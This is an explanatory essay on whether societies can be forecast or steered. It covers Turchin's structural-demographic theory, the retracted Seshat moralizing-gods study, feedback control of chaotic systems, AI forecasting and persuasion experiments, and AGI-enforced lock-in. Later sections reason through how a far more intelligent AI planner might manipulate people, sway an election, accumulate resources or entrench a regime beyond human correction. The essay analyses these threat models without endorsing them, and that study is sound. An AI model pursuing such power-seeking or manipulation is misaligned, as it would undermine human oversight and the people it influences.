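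Turchin and Korotayev reply that they do not predict unrest by counting the years since the last outbreak. They think the long waves are irregular because they come from feedback between wages, elites and the state, so a forecaster should directly measure the pressures that lead to unrest. They left the 50-year cycle out of the model they assessed. This answers the objection to fixed cycles, but the case for the forecast then depends on the index, which has problems with flexibility.

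The index combines seven main quantities: wages, city dwellers, young adults, elite incomes, elite numbers, debt and distrust. If researchers could reasonably measure each in three ways, the index would have 3⁷, or 2,187, possible versions. Because there are only a few crises to explain, some versions would rise before all of them by chance. The anthropologist David Lempert has questioned whether researchers can measure the theory's main variables consistently enough to forecast anything. Turchin replied that cliodynamics is a way of testing hypotheses against one another. Fixing the formula before the outcome is known would prevent researchers from choosing a version that fits, but they have mostly used the index to explain past events.

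Turchin and Korotayev defend this use of the past by noting that geologists and astronomers also test theories on past events. They argue that such a test is fair if the theory's creators did not use those events to build it. They list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They accept that Goldstone's earliest tests were partly circular, because some of the cases he used had also shaped the theory.

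A list of crises can't show how often the index gives false alarms. Suppose the index rose before all 20 crises on a list, but also in 60 periods that stayed peaceful. A rising index would then mean only a 25% chance of a crisis. To learn the true figure, researchers would have to calculate the index for peaceful periods as carefully as for violent ones. Turchin and Korotayev's list does include Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, when Chartists held mass protests for the vote but there was no revolution.

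### Seshat and the moralizing gods

Turchin and others created the Seshat Global History Databank to study more than a small collection of cases. It records historical and archaeological evidence as standard entries, such as a society's population, its levels of government and whether it had writing. By 2019 it covered 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. Researchers can use it to check, region by region, which of two developments usually came first.

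In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others used Seshat in this way for a paper in *Nature* on gods who punish wrongdoing. According to one theory, belief in such gods helped strangers cooperate, which allowed societies to grow large. Whitehouse and his colleagues compared 12 regions before and after the first evidence of this belief. They reported that it appeared only after societies had reached about a million people, so it could not have caused the growth.

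*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that the *Nature* paper's result depended on how missing data were treated. Of the 801 entries on moralizing gods in the analysis, 490 (61%) were marked "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The *Nature* analysis counted all of these as evidence that the belief was absent, but the paper didn't report this.

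This matters because evidence of beliefs usually comes from writing, which small societies seldom had. Suppose that half of all societies believe in moralizing gods, whatever their size, but records of belief survive for only 10% of small societies and 90% of large ones. Anyone who counts "unknown" as "absent" will find moralizing gods in 5% of small societies and 45% of large ones. Seshat's first record of moralizing gods in Hawaii dates from the arrival of Europeans, who wrote about them, though Beheim and colleagues think that Hawaiians probably held such beliefs well before.

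When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance of belief in moralizing gods back by one century in every region, the result reversed, and societies grew faster after the belief appeared than before. One of the original researchers replied, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that an early version of this criticism mishandled regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the belief from societies that were already complex. In the published version, Beheim and colleagues also left those regions out. In the six that remained, growth did not clearly differ before and after the belief appeared, and the original result reversed only when the dates were moved back by 300 years.

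The researchers retracted the *Nature* paper in 2021. Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues then published a new analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), with more data and a different treatment of missing entries. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. In a companion study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to compare several possible causes. They concluded that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, had contributed to both complex societies and moralizing religions, and that neither had directly caused the other.

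The original claim may therefore be true, but the 2019 analysis was not good evidence for it. The criticism does not establish the opposite order either. Nearly all the known entries recorded moralizing gods as present, so a model that uses only those entries will tend to predict such gods almost everywhere. Even a perfect reasoner could not recover a belief that left no trace, and missing evidence of this kind limits any forecast that relies on patterns in ancient history.

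### Tests and forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have applied structural-demographic theory much more often than they have tested it. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works, 35 of them mainly about this theory. Of those 35, sixteen applied it to particular cases and only two set out to test it: Georgescu's study, and Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own side's forecast. Most of the applications reported that the theory fitted without saying what would have counted as a poor fit.

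Some applications still provide useful evidence. Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues found in *Squeezed from the top* (2024) that the index rose before Chile's major political conflicts of the past 80 years, including the 2019 mass protests. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) calculated it for Poland and, according to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, questioned the formula for elites. In 2026 an archaeologist, an economist and a specialist in the origins of states disputed the conclusions of Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation*. One general objection is that finding the same pattern in many societies does not establish its cause.

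Turchin (2026), in *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, accepts that nobody can predict the far future of societies very accurately, but attributes this to mathematical chaos rather than human creativity. He argues that large groups are often easier to predict than individuals. For example, nobody can say which Americans will die by suicide this year, but the total can be predicted to within a small margin. The total is predictable because suicides are mostly separate events, whereas a civil war draws in a whole country at once.

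Turchin also expects the outcome of a crisis to be harder to predict than its approach. In *How Do Societies End "End Times"?* (2025), he compares a society heading for crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. At the crisis point the valley opens out, and the ball can take many paths, some leading to collapse and others avoiding civil war. A study of 168 past crises, which Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe, supports the idea that outcomes vary widely. The consequences were largely unrelated to one another, and there was no typical crisis. A forecaster who knew that a crisis had led to civil war, for example, could infer little about its other consequences.

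Even the length of a crisis is uncertain. Turchin and Korotayev wrote in 2020 that unrest could continue for years, since past periods of instability had a median length of 10 to 15 years. An American period of that length would end between 2021 and 2026 if it began in 2011, or between 2030 and 2035 if it began in 2020. Testing a forecast of when it will end requires defining when it began and how little unrest would count as the end.

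## Whether a far more intelligent planner could steer events it cannot predict

The path of Turchin's rolling ball becomes hard to predict where the valley opens out, which is also where a push has the largest effect. Someone there could choose the ball's direction even if nobody could have predicted it from higher up. A very intelligent planner might therefore greatly influence events it could not foresee, though writers on advanced AI disagree about how much influence it would have.

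### Whether intelligence helps less at long horizons

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows. Even a sophisticated weather model does no better than the seasonal average when forecasting weeks ahead. They expect the same of companies and countries, whose futures depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict.

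Barak and Edelman therefore think AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. People can test software soon after an AI writes it, but they must wait years to judge a ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm that AI runs entirely. If business were like chess, the AI-run firm would win easily. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for an advantage many moves later, and the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work when so much is unpredictable, or that a board would follow one on trust.

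A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, while their conclusion requires every long-term strategy to fail. The objection is logically correct, but the AI would also have to recognise the working strategy in advance.

A more serious objection is that wealth and technology do not behave like the weather. The weather keeps returning to its averages, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries, and each gain can help to produce the next. Suppose two investors have yearly growth that varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and one of them does two points better on average. The chance that the better investor is ahead after T years is

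Φ(0.02T/(0.15√(2T))) = Φ(0.094√T)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. This is 54% after one year, 70% after 30 and 83% after 100. Each investor's wealth becomes harder to predict as time passes, but the better investor's lead becomes more reliable.

A defender of Barak and Edelman could reply that the investor needs no long-term strategy, only slightly better decisions each year. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at short-term decisions, and they expect humans to use it to make those decisions. The disagreement is then about whether humans with AI tools could decide as well and as quickly as an AI acting alone, and chaos theory cannot settle that question.

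In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson agree that extra intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic. But they doubt that humans aided by narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

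### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
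| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Leaders scored lower than doctors, although many leaders earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

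That conclusion does not follow if leaders need other qualities too. Suppose suitability for the top jobs is normally distributed and the jobs go to the most suitable 0.1% of people, who average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Their average test score, also in standard deviations above the mean, is then 3.37 times the correlation between scores and suitability. An average of 0.85, as for the heads of large companies, implies a correlation of about 0.25. Intelligence would be a real advantage in these jobs, but far from the only one. AI Impacts similarly says that companies may accept a less intelligent chief executive with more charisma.

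The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, and the heads of the largest companies score almost as high as lawyers. Running a larger company probably requires longer plans involving more people, so if intelligence mattered less for such plans, scores should fall as company size increases.

Another commenter on the essay questions how Barak and Edelman classify the occupations. Scientists can spend decades on one programme. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. Many chief executives, meanwhile, focus on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election. Even with a better classification, differences among people would be a poor guide to what a planner far more intelligent than any human could do.

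### Plans that depend on exact reactions

AI Impacts describes a kind of story told by people who worry about AI. An AI confined to a computer says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI controlling factories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson reply that no intelligence could carry out such a plan, because at some point the chain would pass through something chaotic.

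They apply the same reasoning to manipulating one person. A superintelligence might try to simulate someone's brain, test thousands of sentences on the copy and use the one that worked best. But where the brain's activity is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon behave differently from the person, so the superintelligence would have to rely on how similar people usually react.

A long plan that relies on people reacting as they usually do will probably fail. If 20 people in turn must each react in a certain way, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the plan has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of success.

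Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay reply that a sensible planner would avoid plans like this. People cannot predict next month's weather, but they build houses that keep out both rain and cold. A robust plan works in many possible futures, so the planner does not need to know which one will happen.

A planner can also watch what happens and try again. If it can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt also has a 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time. With up to two retries per step, the plan succeeds 98% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failure does not make anyone more wary. Heninger and Johnson's argument is therefore strong against a plan fixed in advance but much weaker against a planner that can retry failed steps.

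### Holding a chaotic system at a chosen point

Steering by repeated observation and correction is called feedback control. A driver uses it to stay in lane on a windy day without predicting the gusts. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system this way with very small corrections.

Their method works on the equation from the arms-race model, here with r in place of 4b:

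next y = r × y × (1 − y)

When r is 3.9, y is chaotic. If y is exactly y* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7436, it stays there. But a small difference from y* is multiplied by about 2 − r, or −1.9, at each step, so y soon moves away. From a start of 0.748, which is 0.0044 above y*, the next values are 0.735, 0.759, 0.713, 0.799, 0.627 and 0.912.

Now suppose a controller can see y at each step and change r by up to 0.05, or about 1.3%. Close to y*, the error follows

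next e ≈ −1.9e + 0.1907 × (change in r)

where 0.1907 is y*(1 − y*), the effect of r on the next y. To make the next error almost zero, the controller sets

change in r = (1.9/0.1907) × e ≈ 9.97e

When y is 0.748, the controller raises r by 0.044, which brings the next value to 0.7434, an error of less than 0.0002. The next correction is only −0.0017 and leaves an error of less than a millionth. The controller can hold y there indefinitely without predicting more than one step ahead.

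This works because, under the horizon formula, an observation error δ₀ grows only to δ₀e^(λτ) in the time τ between corrections. If the controller can cancel an error of that size, it can keep steering indefinitely. It has to observe and act within the prediction horizon, but it doesn't need to predict events beyond it.

Small corrections have limits. The controller can begin only when y is within about 0.005 of y*, because a larger error would need a change in r of more than 0.05. Without intervention, y comes that close only about once in a hundred steps. Troy Shinbrot and colleagues showed, also in 1990, that well-chosen nudges can bring a chaotic system to its target much sooner. Small corrections can hold the system only in a state it could have reached by itself, and the corrections must continue. If the controller stopped after the second correction, the error would grow to about 0.1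 within 20 steps.

The method does not require equations for the system. In the same year, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used it to control a magnetic metal ribbon that swayed chaotically, after measuring how the ribbon responded to small changes.

Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun (2022) applied feedback control to a simulation of Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963. On a graph, the model's path looks like a butterfly. It circles one wing an irregular number of times, then crosses to the other. Miyoshi and Sun kept it on one wing by running several forecasts and nudging the system whenever any of them predicted a crossing. With longer forecasts, the nudges could be less than 3% as large as the measurement errors. In later work with Lorenz's 40-variable model, they and a colleague used small nudges to make extreme events rarer.

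### What steering a society would take

To control y, the controller needed frequent observations, an effective way to influence y, knowledge of what its actions would do, and no equally strong opponent. Societies meet each of these conditions only in part.

If each observation of y is off by 0.001, a controller that corrects every step keeps the error near 0.002, but one that corrects only every third step lets it grow to about 0.007, too large to cancel. Many social statistics arrive slowly compared with how far ahead they can usefully be forecast. Figures for quarterly economic growth appear weeks after the quarter ends, and forecasts of growth are useful only one or two quarters ahead. A planner with access to payments, messages and cameras could observe a society much faster than a statistical office does.

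Central banks come closest to steering an economy by feedback. The US Federal Reserve normally sets its interest rate eight times a year and changes it as inflation rises or falls. It can influence average inflation over many years better than inflation in a given month. Professional forecasts of inflation are informative only about nine months ahead, yet American inflation averaged about 2.3% over the two decades to 2016, close to the 2% official target the Fed adopted in 2012. In 2022 inflation passed 9%, partly because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and the Fed needed more than a year of higher rates to bring it down.

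The controller of y does not need to know its lever's effect exactly. If it makes k times the ideal correction, then

next e ≈ −1.9(1 − k)e

and the error shrinks as long as k is between about 0.47 and 1.53. Corrections can therefore be about half or one and a half times the right size. A correction in the wrong direction makes the error grow faster than it would with no correction at all. In a society, a lever's effect may also change once people expect the planner to use it, as Lucas argued. A planner could learn the new effect by trying the lever, but some policies take years to show results.

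Opponents may be the greatest obstacle. An opponent who sees each correction and can change r by the same amount can cancel it, and y then behaves as if nobody were controlling it. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that people who observe and respond faster can undo a more intelligent planner's work. They can also base their decisions on random numbers that the planner cannot predict. The dispute about Barak and Edelman's two firms matters here because humans with good AI tools might be opponents of this kind. They would lose much of this protection if they had to approve each of their tools' responses while the AI planner could act at once.

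### Exact events, better odds and useful resources

How much unpredictability limits a planner depends on its aim. Suppose it wants to decide who will be president in 55 years. The person who would otherwise hold the office may not have been conceived yet, so the planner can't identify them. It could instead choose a living child and help that child at every stage. If reaching the office takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, increasing each chance to 95% would raise the overall chance from 11% to 60%. But the planner would need decades of close involvement and strong influence over every contest, and rivals would have decades to notice.

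A planner that only wants better odds needs much less. Suppose two parties have equal chances in each of a parliament's 101 seats, and the planner can raise one party's chance in each seat from 50% to 55%. If the results are independent, that party's chance of winning a majority rises from 50% to about 84%. The planner still could not predict which seats the party would win, and an observer could hardly detect the planner's influence on any one seat.

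A planner could also gather resources that are useful in most futures, such as money, computing power, information and allies. This requires the least foresight, because the planner can wait to see what happens before deciding how to use them. With enough resources, the planner might even be able to keep institutions from changing for a very long time, which is called lock-in. The main obstacle is that other people want the same resources and may resist a planner that gains too many.

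Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for exact events in the distant future and weakest for gathering resources. In all these cases, the planner still has to know the short-term effects of its actions.

### Whether AI can predict the effects of an action

A conditional forecast is not enough for a planner. It needs a causal forecast, which gives the probability of one event if someone makes another happen. Alexander illustrates the difference with an election and the economy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. If it is bad, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year. If it is good, these chances are 40% and 20%. The winner has no effect on the economy at all. The chance of a bad economy the next year is then

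(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 53%

if the opposition wins, and about 33% if it loses. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a planner who helped the government win in order to protect the economy would achieve nothing.

One remedy is to compare cases in which everything else is the same. If the economy is bad before the election, the later risk is 70% whoever wins, so the winner makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such cases, which is too many for human forecasters but not for AI. The comparison works only if the list includes every important fact that affects both the election and the economy. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool when the condition is a choice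 they control.

AI seems to be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this in a test around late 2025. In November 2026, experts told him that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts. The institute was preparing a better test.

Predicting experimental results is a clearer test of causal forecasting, because an experimenter decides who receives the treatment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked AI models to predict the results of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, from their published plans. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. For 862 results from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its average squared error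 was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Some of this error came from chance variation in the experiments. Where the data allowed a correction for that, Astra's error was less than half the error from predicting the average effect. Most of the models' uncertainty estimates were also accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges given as 80% likely to contain the result did so 75% to 83% of the time. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict.

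In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, an older model, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

AI models have done worse at predicting the effects of sudden changes in strategy games. Li and colleagues altered saved Freeciv games, for example by changing a civilization's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, then compared the continuation with one from the unaltered game. They scored predicted effects by

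score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 points and a model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3.

Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts as much after irrelevant alterations as after relevant ones. Even when they had the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true size. A controller that overestimated its effect on y that badly would correct too little to hold y in place. Some of the error was avoidable, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone but 0.13 with a manual of the game's rules and patterns. Chance events limited the best possible score to about 0.39. Li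 and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in Vivalt's study.

In Lee and colleagues' disease simulation, AI models did better at predicting the effect of a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Vaccination, like many treatments in economic trials, is a familiar intervention with a well-understood effect. The Freeciv changes were less familiar, and other civilizations could react to them.

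Even imperfect causal forecasts can help someone act. Li and colleagues had AI models advise a computer player in 36 Freeciv games and compared the results with those from plans the player had reviewed by itself. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the player's score by an average of 1.3 and 1.4 points, respectively. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.7 points, although Kimi K3 was the best of the three at ordinary forecasting. In one game, Opus corrected the player's assumption that a possible loss was certain, and its advice to spend the remaining gold on a single defender saved two cities. Sol once recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The sample is small, but it suggests that models that forecast well don't always give good advice.

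### Persuasion as a lever

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that great intelligence makes anyone much more persuasive, and mention that humans, though far more intelligent than dogs, find it hard to get a dog to give up a bone. AI Impacts suggests checking how much the most skilled human manipulators can achieve, but does not do so. Large experiments now give some idea of how persuasive AI is.

David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that promoted one side in an election, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that in the United States in 2024, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements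 in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

Much of AI's persuasive effect wears off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and contacted the participants again after a median of ten months. AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every three and a half months. A planner would therefore have to repeat the persuasion, and these results do not show whether it would work as well the second time.

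AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not change behaviour most, so a planner could not judge its success from opinion surveys alone. The effect may also be hard to reproduce on a large scale with unpaid participants.

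Covert persuasion has worked much less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the eight-week covert campaign. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI could change people's minds without their noticing.

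These effects are large enough to matter in a close election. NoypiGeeks, a news site, reports a simulation by the researchers in which about one in 25 American voters changed their voting intention. Suppose an AI talks to a million people who plan to vote against a candidate, just before an election that is expected to be tied, in a state with six million voters. If one in 25 switches sides, the margin changes by 80,000 votes, or 1.3 percentage points. If the expected margin is off by an average of 3.3 points, as in the 2024 polls, the candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 63%. The AI would first have to get a million people to talk to it, and a similar campaign by the other side could cancel most of the gain.

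Persuasion of this strength is much less useful for a plan that depends on particular people. An increase of 12.8 percentage points means about 13 more signatures from every 100 people, and the other 87 do what they would have done anyway. Suppose a plan needs five people to agree in turn, and persuasion raises each one's chance of agreeing from 30% to 43%. The chance that all five agree is still only 1.5%. A more capable AI might do much better, especially if it could also offer money, make threats or befriend someone for years, but none of these experiments tested that.

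## Whether the distant future could be made predictable by fixing institutions in place

The effects of persuasion mostly fade within months, but some rules last for centuries. Someone who could keep a constitution from ever changing would know its text 500 years from now, without predicting any of the elections, wars or inventions in between. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this possible, and that institutions run by AGI could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years.

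No human institution has lasted anywhere near that long. But William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that constant change in the past does not mean change will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

### How AI could keep a constitution from changing

Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. In MacAskill's summary of the argument, it would take the four steps below, each shown with its main assumption.

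| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Train an AGI to enforce the constitution | Developers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend |
| Make all military and police robots obey the constitution | Nobody can build or capture a force strong enough to defeat them |
| Store copies of the AGI in many places | No disaster or enemy can destroy or alter all of them |
| Reload the original AGI to check that later AIs still have the same goals | The original can judge AIs and situations that did not exist when developers trained it |

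Random copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose the government keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check. The chance that two or more are damaged is about 0.03%. If only one is damaged, the government can identify it by comparing the three and replace it with a good copy. More copies would make the risk negligible.

But if the AGI misunderstood the constitution from the start, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The comparison holds only if the AGI would rule as its constitution's authors would have, even on questions they never imagined.

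### What usually ends a regime

Rulers die, and their successors often undo their work. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and within a year Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. MacAskill uses such cases to show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs, but this one also shows how much can depend on how long a ruler lives.

Advanced technology could remove that limit. A ruler might live indefinitely, or leave behind an AI with nearly the same personality. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. A regime could also choose the values of the next generation of AIs, and perhaps of children, so that nobody would want to rebel. And once a society had discovered nearly everything it could, few new inventions would be left to disrupt it.

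Rival powers are harder to remove. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. If several powers stay roughly equal, each could still preserve its own system as long as defence is much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually overcame it. Rival powers could also have AIs enforce a permanent treaty, though each would have to understand the others' AIs well enough to trust them.

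The people in charge may also disagree or change their minds. Suppose ten rulers each have a 1% chance per year of turning against an agreement, and any one of them can end it. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An AGI could enforce the agreement against them only if they had given up their power to change it. They could not then correct a mistake in it, which is a good reason to keep that power.

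A government does not need perfect control at the start to stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill describes one that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but will eventually lose power. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

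### How much this century could settle

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because rulers might be able to change a society but never choose to. An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, its consequences last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. For example, if the United States or China became permanently dominant, its form of government might change many times, but it could still matter which country had won.

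MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either good (a value of 1) or bad (a value of 0), with equal chances. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reducing it by a third gives about 0.167, which is the variance when one outcome has a 79% chance and the other 21%. An observer in 2100 would then know considerably more about the distant future than we do, but would still be far from certain.

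Even if the estimate is right, it is little help to forecasters today. The observer in 2100 would know who had gained power and what they wanted, but both are hard to predict now, just as the final mix of colours in the urn is hard to predict before the first draw.

### How long a chosen state would last

Suppose someone establishes a state of society that has a probability r of ending each year. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, and its expected duration is about 1/r years.

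| Yearly risk | Expected duration | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A state with a 1% risk of losing control each year is very unlikely to keep it for several centuries. The two risks are also hard to tell apart early on. Someone who initially considers them equally likely, and then watches the state survive for a century, should be only 73% confident that the risk is the lower one.

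A change can outlast the influence of the person who made it. Suppose a reform has a 0.01% chance per year of being reversed, but without the reformer, other people would have had a 1% chance per year of achieving it. The reformer makes a difference only until the reform is reversed or others would have achieved it. That difference lasts about 99 years on average (1/(0.0001 + 0.01)), even though the reform itself lasts 10,000 years on average. The same can apply even to human extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually.

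*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models both ways of losing influence. Longtermism is the view that we should usually choose what to do mainly by its possible effects on the far future. The model compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, while work against threats such as engineered pandemics would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately assumes a tiny increase of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in 100 trillion.

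After those thousand years, the benefit continues until some event makes the earlier success irrelevant. This could be a later catastrophe, or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced ours. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which is almost the same as (1 − r)ᵗ when r is small. If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life every year, the expected benefit is about

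2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × 1/r = 0.00012/r

This is more than 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one such event every 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars, the amount at stake grows with time, and the work is worth more than the health programme if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years.

These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system later supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, r could be as high as 0.006 even without settling other stars. Tarsney also shows that a small chance of a very stable future can largely determine the result. A one in a thousand chance of settling the stars, combined with a one in a thousand chance that r would then be at most a millionth, makes the survival work worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme.

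Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection that the far future is unpredictable, but worries that it may do so only because of tiny chances of enormous benefits. The result is weak evidence that anyone can control the far future, because an action can have a huge expected value and still be almost certain to change nothing.

Tarsney also expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can reverse a reform or achieve it on their own. MacAskill's argument implies that AI could greatly reduce the risk of reversal. Past institutions cannot settle this disagreement, because none of them had AI to enforce its rules.

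### Whether the effects of actions fade

Most actions are not attempts to fix anything in place, but Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that their effects do not simply die away. Even the small delay from helping someone across a road can change who is born, and the effects of that change continue for as long as there are people.

The unforeseen effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose helping someone across the road does one unit of good and also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit. Their total has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 units, so the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4%.

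The philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument, the consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones. If consequentialism were true, we could hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because we can't know all its later effects. But we do know that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

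Greaves replies that we can still compare the expected consequences of two actions. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping is just as likely to. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so helping is still better by one unit. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

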